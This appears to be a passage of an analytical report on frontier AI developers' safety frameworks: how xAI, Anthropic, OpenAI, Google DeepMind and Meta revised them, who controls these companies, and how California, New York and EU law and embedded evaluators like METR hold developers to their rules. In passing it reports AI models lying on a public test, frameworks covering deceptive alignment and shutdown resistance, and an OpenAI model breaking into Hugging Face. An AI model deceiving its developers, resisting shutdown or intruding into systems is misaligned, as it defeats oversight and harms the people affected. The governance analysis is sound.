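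xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, drops both limits. The company now promises to proceed only if it judges the risks "acceptable". It mentions risk tiers but doesn't publish them. This edition is stricter in other ways. It adds harmful manipulation to the risks covered, applies the acceptable-risk test to development as well as release, and includes insiders and state-backed hackers among the threats its security must address.

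xAI may have been close to having to make a decision under its limit on lying. It reported a lying rate of 43 per cent for Grok 4 and as high as 49 per cent for a version of Grok 4.1 in November 2025. Later models may have done better, and the company may have had good reasons to abandon a crude test. But the new limit depends on what xAI considers acceptable, so only xAI can apply it, whereas anyone with access to Grok could check the old one using a public test.

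The company also removed the numbers as its models, by its own account, became more dangerous. In December it wrote that they were still worse than a human professional at offensive hacking. By June it wrote that frontier models could give attackers "meaningful uplift" in finding targets and developing exploits.

### Fourteen revisions compared

The table below covers the main revisions at five developers. "Stricter" means a developer has to do more, or do it sooner, before it can go ahead, and "looser" means the opposite. "Clearer" means the wording changed but the duty didn't, and "mixed" means some duties grew while others shrank. A revision affects a limit if it changes what the developer may do or which tests and thresholds apply, and it affects authority if it changes who applies, waives or rewrites the rules.

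| Revision | Main change | Direction | Touches | Days from a nearby event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Oct 2024 | Tests half as often; new AI research threshold | Mixed | Limit | 7 before the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Anthropic, Mar 2025 | New weapons threshold; no promise to define tests a level ahead | Mixed | Limit | 35 after Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Skilled insiders outside the security standard | Looser | Limit | 8 before Claude Opus 4 |
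| Anthropic, Feb 2026 | No promise to pause; Risk Reports added | Mixed | Limit | 19 after Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Anthropic, early Apr 2026 | Research threshold explained | Clearer | Limit | 5 before Claude Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic, late Apr 2026 | Trust can request outside review and approves the reviewers | Stricter | Authority | 22 after Claude Mythos Preview |
| OpenAI, Apr 2025 | Competitor clause; persuasion dropped; safeguards assessed separately | Mixed | Both | 1 before o3 |
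| Google DeepMind, Feb 2025 | Deceptive alignment added; autonomy no longer separate | Mixed | Limit | 1 before the general release of Gemini 2.0 |
| Google DeepMind, Sept 2025 | Manipulation and resistance to shutdown added | Stricter | Limit | 57 before Gemini 3 Pro |
| Google DeepMind, Apr 2026 | Lower thresholds; stronger security | Stricter | Limit | 57 after Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Meta, Apr 2026 | Softer instructions; wider definitions; named decision-makers | Mixed | Both | Same day as Muse Spark |
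| xAI, Aug 2025 | Two numerical limits; weaker promise to notify police | Mixed | Limit | 42 after Grok 4 |
| xAI, Dec 2025 | Lower casualty figure for a catastrophe | Stricter | Limit | 2 before California's law took effect |
| xAI, June 2026 | Numerical limits removed; manipulation added | Mixed | Limit | 33 before EU enforcement powers began |

Eight revisions are mixed, four are stricter, one is looser and one is clearer. These totals depend heavily on judgment. A reader who considered Anthropic's February 2026 revision and the latest revisions from Meta and xAI mainly looser would count four looser revisions, the same number as stricter ones. The totals also give Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause the same weight as its footnote about insiders.

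The sample is small, and Anthropic accounts for six of the fourteen revisions. It omits two smaller Anthropic updates from May and July 2026, as well as other developers such as Microsoft, which published an edition of its framework in February 2026. The revisions also aren't independent, because companies read one another's frameworks and respond to the same laws. The sample can therefore show that developers both loosen and tighten their rules, but not establish an industry trend or its cause.

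The dates are weaker evidence than they look, because developers release models so often that a revision can easily fall near a release by chance. If a company releases a major model every 60 days, a revision on a random date has a 27 per cent chance of falling within eight days of a release, as Anthropic's change on insiders did. The chance of falling within one day is only about 3 per cent, so it is unlikely that the revisions by Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all did so by chance.

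Such close timing can still be innocent, because a company may want to publish its new rules alongside the first model it has tested under them. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta evaluated Muse Spark under the updated framework. But Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its AI systems, so it could have known a lot about the model when it finished the rules. Meta concluded that Muse Spark lacked the autonomy to pose the new loss-of-control risks. That conclusion may be correct, but it also meant that Meta didn't have to give anything up the first time it applied those rules.

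Law explains some of the changes better than learning, competition, self-interest or inertia does. xAI took its casualty figure from California law, and in June 2026 it took the term "harmful manipulation" from the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but it covers harmful manipulation in the separate document it wrote to meet its legal obligations. So lawmakers have influenced which risks developers cover, though developers still write the frameworks.

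### Limits change more often than authority

If executives are protecting their power to decide, they are likely to rewrite limits readily but seldom give outsiders authority over releases. The table seems at first to support this strongly, since thirteen of the fourteen revisions changed a limit and only three changed who decides.

Most of that difference may reflect what frameworks contain. If nine in ten provisions are limits, and each revision changes one provision at random, about nine in ten revisions will change a limit. Thirteen out of fourteen, or 93 per cent, is close to that.

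The three changes to authority are better evidence, though the sample is very small. OpenAI slightly reduced its board's role. Meta replaced an unnamed leadership team with two named executives, which makes it clearer who is responsible but gives outsiders no power. Only Anthropic gave more power to people outside management, by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust a new role in outside review. None of the three companies gave an outside body a general power to stop a release.

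There are several possible counterexamples:

- Anthropic needs the approval of both its board and the Trust if a Risk Report relies heavily on the danger from rivals' models.
- Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company.
- Signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors.
- Google had outsiders test its newest model, as Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) records.

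The first is the strongest because it lets the Trust block a particular argument for going ahead, although Anthropic designed the Trust and decided when it would have this power. The others mainly give outsiders information or a chance to criticise. This suggests a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which developers are more willing to let outsiders see and comment than decide.

Developers may have reasons besides self-interest to disclose more without sharing decisions. Executives are responsible for their companies' products, and they may reasonably object to giving a veto to someone who wouldn't bear the consequences of using it. Few outside bodies know a developer's systems well enough to make quick decisions about them. Laws have mostly required developers to publish their rules and have seldom given them a reason to share decisions. A stronger test of a developer's motives would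 be whether it gives a veto to an outsider when a competent one is available and the law permits it.

### How outside researchers score developers

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments they had made to the White House since 2023, a measure that doesn't depend on counting revisions. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

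Wang and her colleagues could count only what companies had disclosed. A company that scored zero for security might have had poor protection or might have kept its protection secret, which can be sensible. The scores are therefore better evidence of how much outsiders can check these promises than of whether companies kept them.

In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria drawn from industries where accidents can be disastrous. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent.

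A developer could improve a lot by borrowing from its rivals, but even the best parts of all twelve frameworks combined would fall well short of what SaferAI wanted. The developers could object that the comparison is premature, since engineers understand aircraft and reactors much better than anyone understands frontier models. The scores also measure written rules, so a company with a good document and careless staff could score well.

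The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. The winter 2025 edition graded eight companies on evidence in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, got grades around D. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI systems that might threaten humanity's survival.

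A letter grade combines many judgments that other experts might weigh differently. The panel also relied largely on public information and on a survey that companies could decline to answer, so it may have rewarded openness as well as safety. Still, the panel and SaferAI both found big gaps at every developer, despite using different methods. Both assessments predate the 2026 revisions, so they can't show whether those revisions helped.

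### What the public record misses

Automated trackers can find changes in published rules but don't judge them well. In July 2026, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that monitors companies' policies, logged a change to Meta's framework. Only a news link had changed, and it now led to a story about a data centre in Louisiana. The service marked the change as unimportant. A tracker that compares texts would also miss OpenAI's narrow reading of its misalignment rule and the transfer of Google's risk assessors, because neither changed a framework.

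These gaps could make developers look better or worse than they are. Google writes that its security often exceeds the levels it recommends, which would make its practice stricter than its written rules. Another company might neglect a rule it never formally weakened. Developers also choose how much attention to draw to a revision. Google's April 2026 edition was its first without a press release, according to the GovAI reviewer, even though it was mostly stricter.

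A developer without a framework can't appear in a table of revisions. Suppose one company publishes ten protections and later removes three, while another publishes none. Only the first has loosened its rules, but it still promises seven more protections than the second. Any count of broken or weakened promises is therefore unfair to companies that made many promises, including Anthropic.

The same omission hides some of the tightening. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a framework. Publishing a first framework can be a bigger step than anything in the table, but it isn't a revision. A company that worries about criticism of later changes may decide never to publish one, or may write one so vague that it never needs weakening.

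## Who inside an AI company gains from the present rules?

Developers often rewrite their limits but seldom change who makes the decisions. Self-interest could explain this if the people in charge care more about keeping the decision than about any particular limit. Each group in and around a company has different things to gain or lose:

| Group | If a limit is relaxed | If a limit is tightened | If an outside body decides |
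|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Shares may rise faster, but they take more blame for an accident | Growth slows, but the company may look more trustworthy | They lose authority that money can't easily replace |
| Other managers | They meet launch dates more easily | They miss targets | They lose control of schedules, but can blame someone else for a delay |
| Employees with shares | They may get richer sooner | They may wait longer to get rich | They lose little power, because few had any |
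| Investors | Revenue comes earlier, with a higher chance of disaster | Rivals may take customers | Returns become harder to predict |
| Suppliers of computing power | Demand grows faster | New orders slow down, though existing contracts still pay | Demand becomes harder to predict |
| Safety staff | They have less influence over launches | They get more people, computers and influence | They gain an ally, or a competitor for their jobs |

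People often act against these incentives. The groups also overlap, since a safety researcher may own shares and a cloud company may own part of the developer it supplies.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before a flotation, sets out five classes of stock:

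| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | 49.9 per cent of ordinary votes | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds the only share | 50.1 per cent of ordinary votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
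| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four founders can outvote all the other shareholders, because a majority of the founders decides how to cast the Class F vote. If they can't form a majority, the Class F share generally follows the Class A holders' vote. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the arrangement starts to end once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days. Anthropic then waits another 450 days before taking the share back without payment.

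The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Each held roughly 240 million Class A shares before the flotation and sold about 3.4 million of them, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the closing price on 30 November, each founder's remaining shares were worth about $25 billion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would leave about $5 billion. A founder who keeps the pledge gets only 20 cents of every extra dollar that relaxing a limit adds to the value of his shares. But Lichtenberg notes that he would keep his part in the controlling vote even after giving away 98 per cent of them.

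So the pledge makes greed a weaker explanation for the founders' decisions, but it doesn't affect their interest in power. They increased that power shortly before the IPO. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared Anthropic's drafts and found no founder share in the first, filed confidentially in June. By September the company was asking shareholders to approve the new arrangement, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

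This fits the view that people in authority protect their authority, but there is also a decent argument for the Class F share. Without it, those votes would have gone to ordinary investors, who might have wanted faster releases. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes Anthropic's reason, that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". A founder would have asked for this share whether he wanted to protect the mission or his own position.

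The founders' 50.1 per cent affects safety rules only indirectly, because the board, not the shareholders, approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The board's composition therefore matters more. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the board had seven seats in early October 2026. The Trust had filled three of its four seats, and the vacancy left it without a majority. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and an investors' representative. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could break a tie. If the Trust's three directors had opposed a weaker policy and the other three had supported it, he could have decided the matter, unless he had a conflict of interest. He is also one of the two people who propose changes to the policy.

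The trustees have no financial stake and choose their own successors, so they have less reason than anyone else at the top of Anthropic to want a limit relaxed. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that they can't manage the company or set its strategy. They choose directors and give advice. Replacing a director over one doubtful release would be drastic. Since April 2026, the Trust can also request an outside review and approve the reviewers, which is easier to do. The review lets trustees check whether management's account of a risk is sound before deciding whether to replace anyone.

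They may need that help. The four trustees in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. thezvi thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

### Can founders and employees overrule the Trust?

Thezvi also reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. If he is right, the Trust is a much weaker check than it appears, because the founders it is supposed to restrain could remove it with their employees' help.

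On the cover of the filing, Anthropic wrote that the Trust "generally" elects and removes the Class T directors and that employees' Class E stock carries votes "only on certain limited matters". This wording leaves room for an override of the Trust but doesn't describe one. The founders can't use their ordinary votes to choose the Class T directors, because the Class F share counts only towards the other seats. An override would have to change or end the Trust's powers.

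When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Loops found no such mechanism in the certificate of incorporation in force before the company went public. That certificate let stockholders convert the Trust's special stock into ordinary shares only if the Trust agreed. Loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

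So thezvi's claim is plausible, since an override existed in 2023 and the founders now hold most of the ordinary votes. But Popular AI describes Class E as voting on "specified protections", which could mean that employees must consent before anyone weakens the Trust, and that would make an override harder. It also matters how Anthropic distributes these votes. According to thezvi, employees receive them almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. These employees may care more than most about the mission, but they still work for the founders.

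Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Investors would then find it harder to replace the board quickly.

### Investors and suppliers

Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November listed $895.4 billion in contractual obligations, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The company estimated that it might pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without fixed amounts. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) reports that the vast majority of the $895.4 billion is for computing power and infrastructure. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion. At that rate, it would need about 13 years to bring in $895.4 billion, though its revenue has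 been growing very quickly.

Some of these contracts require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the computers. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, put such commitments at $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft. A short pause in training may waste little, because Anthropic can use the computers to serve customers instead. It was already renting extra capacity, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links its third-quarter loss to that expense. A pause long enough to stop revenue growing would be far more dangerous. The executives who signed these contracts therefore have a stronger reason to avoid long pauses than they had in 2023, even if their views about risk haven't changed.

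It can be hard to tell what a group wants, as with Google. It sells computing power to Anthropic, agreed to buy $30 billion of Anthropic's notes, and competes with it through Google DeepMind. If Anthropic held back a model for a year, Google would still collect its guaranteed payments and might win some of Anthropic's customers, but its investment could lose value. Google's Class N shares give it almost no vote, so any influence it has probably comes from Anthropic's need for more computing power and money later.

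Anthropic warned ordinary investors that they would have little say and that safety might reduce their returns. Its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit. The draft Reuters saw in September included a warning that decisions might conflict with the company's "short, medium or long-term financial interests". An investor who bought shares after reading this would find it hard to claim that Anthropic had promised to put profit first.

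Lawyers write such warnings partly to prevent lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of a company's plans. The same filing also gave investors reasons to expect the company to move fast. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic's main plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. He also concluded that the company would accept outside evaluators even if its rivals didn't, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. About a month later, Anthropic contradicted the point about slowing down by announcing a delay of its own.

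### How OpenAI's board lost its chief executive and then its seats

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the clearest case of people at an AI company fighting over who makes its decisions. A nonprofit controlled the business, and the nonprofit's six directors could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. Investors and employees had no vote on the board, and OpenAI warned investors to think of their money as something close to a donation.

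On 17 November four directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman of the board, and he resigned. The directors had the legal power to do this, but they gave almost no details, so staff and investors had little reason to take their side.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed. On 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Adam D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

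OpenAI's employees had money at stake in Altman's dismissal. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy shares from staff at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Suppose an employee expected to sell $1 million of shares, and thought the chance of a sale was 90 per cent if Altman returned and 20 per cent if he didn't. His return would be worth $700,000 to her in expected sale proceeds, whatever she thought of him as a manager.

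She may have signed for reasons other than money. Many employees admired Altman, thought the directors had acted recklessly, or feared that the company would collapse. Signing also became easier as more people signed, because nobody wanted to be left at an empty company. The number of signatures therefore exaggerates how strongly each person felt, but it shows that employees had an effective veto, even though no document gave them one.

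Altman's motive is even harder to explain by money, since he held no direct equity in OpenAI. He did have authority to regain, which would matter more under the theory about losing power. The three outside directors who voted to dismiss him also held no equity, so they had no obvious financial gain to make. Sutskever, the fourth, had a financial stake in the company that lay at risk of losing value in the crisis.

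People still disagree about how far the dispute concerned safety. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale finished a review for the new board. OpenAI's summary attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about product safety or the pace of development. The firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. In May, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had left, said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be true, since a board can lose trust in its chief executive over what he tells it about safety without objecting to a particular product.

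### What safety staff stand to lose

Safety staff gain influence from strict limits, so outsiders should discount a safety team's claim that it needs more people, as they discount a sales team's claim that it needs fewer rules. But many safety researchers own shares in their company, which gives them a financial reason to keep quiet.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign, although he believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the condition and said it would not take back shares anyone had earned. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about it.

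Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is good evidence that he meant what he said, because he expected to lose a lot of money by it. Outsiders can infer much less from the silence of colleagues who signed, since some may have had no complaints and others may have needed the money.

### Money for investors and control for the nonprofit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would own shares in the business but give up control of it. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

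OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the business, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The old structure had capped investors' profits, with the earliest investors limited to 100 times what they had put in. The new one gave them ordinary, uncapped shares. Investors gained financially, and the nonprofit kept the authority to appoint the directors of the business.

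The attorneys general attached several conditions that bear directly on safety decisions:

- On questions of safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only the mission, and must set aside shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, and can stop a release.
- The chair of that committee can't sit on the board of the business, though he can observe its meetings.
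- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors had to be people with no seat on the board of the business.

The committee's power is probably harder to remove than anything in the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI agreed to it with state officials. But the conditions still allowed most directors to serve on the boards of both the business and the nonprofit. The same person can therefore approve a sales plan for the business and review its safety for the nonprofit. That person may do both jobs honestly, but is a weaker check than someone who only reviews safety.

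The Foundation's wealth also gives its directors a conflict of interest. Its 26 per cent stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, and it plans to spend the money on good causes. If its directors stop a release, the Foundation may have less to give away. Anthropic's Trust does not have this conflict because its special share carries no economic rights.

### When caution and profit point the same way

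Several decisions in 2026 suggest that executives care about more than the next few months' profit. OpenAI paused training and shelved a finished model. Anthropic put off its next big training run. Each company gave up time it considered valuable in a close race.

These delays could still increase profits in the long run. If a model broke into a customer's systems, the company could lose far more than it would from a six-week delay, and a reputation for caution can attract customers and staff. So the delays are evidence against the idea that executives always choose speed, but they don't prove that anybody sacrificed money for safety.

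On 30 November, when Amodei announced the training delay, Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9 per cent, to close at $106.45, according to WPXI. Each founder's remaining shares gained about $3.5 billion in value, of which about $700 million would be left after the pledge to charity. One day's price is not enough to conclude that investors reward safety or that Amodei announced the delay to raise the price.

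Amodei published his essay the same day, calling for regulation and a slower pace across the industry. Investors may have liked the prospect of rules that would also slow Anthropic's rivals. Or they may have thought that a company willing to wait must have a very strong lead. The delay was also partly public already, because Anthropic had mentioned one of more than a month in its October filing. For shareholders who had read the filing, mainly the details and the reasons were new.

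The shares had also been trading for only seven days, far too short to know how much their price normally moved. Most of the company's stock was not yet for sale. Anthropic raised $81 billion, and the press had expected the company to be worth $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, so the public had bought only about a twentieth of it. When few shares are available, a modest rise in demand can move the price a lot.

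A researcher could do better by subtracting the day's movement in similar companies' shares. If those had risen by 10 per cent, only about 6 points of Anthropic's rise would need a separate explanation. Minute-by-minute prices might show whether the jump followed the essay. The best evidence would come from a series of unexpected delays at several companies, announced without other news. Without that, the episode is evidence only that investors don't automatically punish a delay.

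### Sincere beliefs that happen to pay

An executive acts in bad faith if he says a limit is unnecessary while privately believing it is needed. But he may sincerely believe it is unnecessary, and believe it partly because the limit would leave him with less money or authority. In that case he isn't lying, and he may well be right.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer showed how easily people's interests can bias their judgement in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of people the file from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, made one person the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and asked them to agree on a settlement. Each person also guessed what a judge would award and could earn a bonus for an accurate guess. Twenty-eight per cent of pairs failed to agree when they learned their roles before reading the file,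 compared with 6 per cent when they learned them afterwards. Everyone had the same facts and a reason to judge them accurately, but people who already knew their side read the file in their own favour.

Anthropic's founders believe that the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier of AI, and this belief also justifies their running a very valuable company. They left OpenAI in 2020, when nobody could have known that their shares would be worth billions, which is some evidence that they are sincere. But people can find it harder to question a belief they adopted for good reasons once their company depends on it.

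Documents from the time of a decision would help distinguish bad faith from sincere bias. OpenAI says that one of its safeguards against misalignment applied only to models with long-range autonomy. If drafts from early 2025 contained that condition, OpenAI was probably explaining what it had always meant. If messages from February 2026 showed staff agreeing that the safeguard applied and a manager looking for another reading so that a launch could go ahead, that would be bad faith. It would also help to know whether Anthropic's security team proposed the exclusion of skilled insiders for its own reasons or managers asked for it because the standard was about to apply.

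Bias leaves less evidence than bad faith, because the people affected don't notice it. One way to look for it is to give the same evidence to people with no stake in the answer. METR's review of Anthropic's private Risk Report came close to this. METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low, which counts against bad faith on that question, but it had doubts about the research threshold, so some bias remains possible there. Another way is to ask executives, before the tests begin, which results would persuade them to stop. If an executive names a result and then explains it away when it occurs, something besides the evidence is affecting his judgment.

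The remedies differ too. A large penalty may deter a manager who knows he is breaking a rule, but it has much less effect on one who thinks he is following it. In his case, giving the decision to someone whose shares, job and reputation don't depend on the launch would help more.

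## Can outsiders hold a developer to its rules?

Since January 2026, a large AI developer that breaks its published safety framework may be breaking the law in California. It can avoid this by weakening the framework first, as long as it publishes and explains the change.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53's heaviest duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and take in more than $500 million a year. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to publish a framework, comply with it and review it every year. After a "material modification", they have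 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define a material modification, so a developer might treat an important footnote as a minor edit.

Suppose Heron's framework requires 30 days of testing, and the developer wants to release Heron after 10. If it goes ahead, it breaks its framework and the state's attorney general can sue. If it first changes "30" to "10", it can release Heron the same day and has up to a month to justify the change. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the release date, so a careful reader might notice the shorter test. But the law does much more to punish a developer for breaking a rule in its framework than for weakening the rule first.

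The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation (ZwillGen, 2025). Lawmakers cut it from $10 million while narrowing the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million roughly every eight minutes. A fine of that size wouldn't deter a company from skipping a test that was delaying a major release, but a public lawsuit might if it worried customers or investors.

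SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But most kinds of incident count only if they cause harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI therefore might not have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

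New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic supported both laws and a similar transparency bill in Illinois, SB 315, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

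The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of $68 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the EU's code of practice. Signatories must record how and why they changed each version of their framework, and send the AI Office an unredacted copy of that version within five business days. They must also have qualified outsiders test their riskiest models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find a suitable evaluator. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show compliance in another way.

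Enforcement is at an early stage. In California, critics complained that OpenAI had broken its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. Separately, thezvi reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order halting further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards. If granted, the order would restrain OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine.

### One framework for the law, another for the company

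A law that requires developers to follow their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic responded to SB 53 by writing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and keeping the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objected that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its voluntary policy and contains nothing binding on how the company uses models internally. In his review of Amodei's November essay, thezvi complained that Anthropic has one submission for the law and another "for real". California can't penalise Anthropic merely for breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy. That policy has the stronger promises, so the law may not cover the ones that readers care about most.

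Amodei replied to Calvin in October 2026 and, according to thezvi's summary, defended both the separate framework and the rewritten policy as necessary for flexibility. The argument has some merit. If finishing its 2024 tests three days late had risked a lawsuit, Anthropic might have promised tests every year instead of every three months, or promised nothing about timing. A voluntary document lets the company set a demanding goal before it knows whether it can meet that goal.

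This is a reason to leave experimental goals out of the legal document, but not to leave out every demanding rule. Since February, Anthropic has needed approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust for certain Risk Reports, a rule it can follow without inventing any new technique. It could put that rule in the compliance framework and leave the test schedules in the voluntary policy.

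SB 53 still covers some statements about the voluntary policy. It bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they concern, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If Anthropic skipped a step in its voluntary policy and then knowingly told the public it had taken it, the false statement could be illegal even though skipping the step was not.

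OpenAI also has two documents, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework. It published the second three months after critics based their February complaint on the first, though the timing may be a coincidence, because the new document also serves the EU's code. The split may not weaken OpenAI's promises, since the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and a court could decide that the two belong together. But anyone who repeated the complaint today would first have to show which document the law enforces.

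### Reviewers inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors have. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. Reviewers at the lowest level study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Reviewers at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. Only METR has the highest level, which adds employee-like access.

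Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand. METR can then say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified, without revealing the removed text, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This makes it harder for Anthropic to suppress a finding by calling it a trade secret. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

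Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no stake in the company and to be financially independent of it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. But AI companies do let it use their models for free, including for its own research and engineering, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. So METR could publish a hostile report without losing a fee, but it might lose the access it needs for future reports.

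Anthropic also chose METR, and could presumably end the arrangement, since no law requires it. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs adds that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

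Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports developed more gradually. In February 2026, as thezvi noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic promised only to "work towards" comprehensive public reviews. Since April the Trust has had the right to approve the reviewers, so management no longer makes the choice alone. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. It has the lowest level of access, so it needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

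METR agreed with the August report that the risk was low but questioned the report's method. Such criticism is useful because a poor method that produces the right answer for one model could be wrong about the next. If reviewers could only approve or reject the conclusion, readers would never learn that the method needed improvement.

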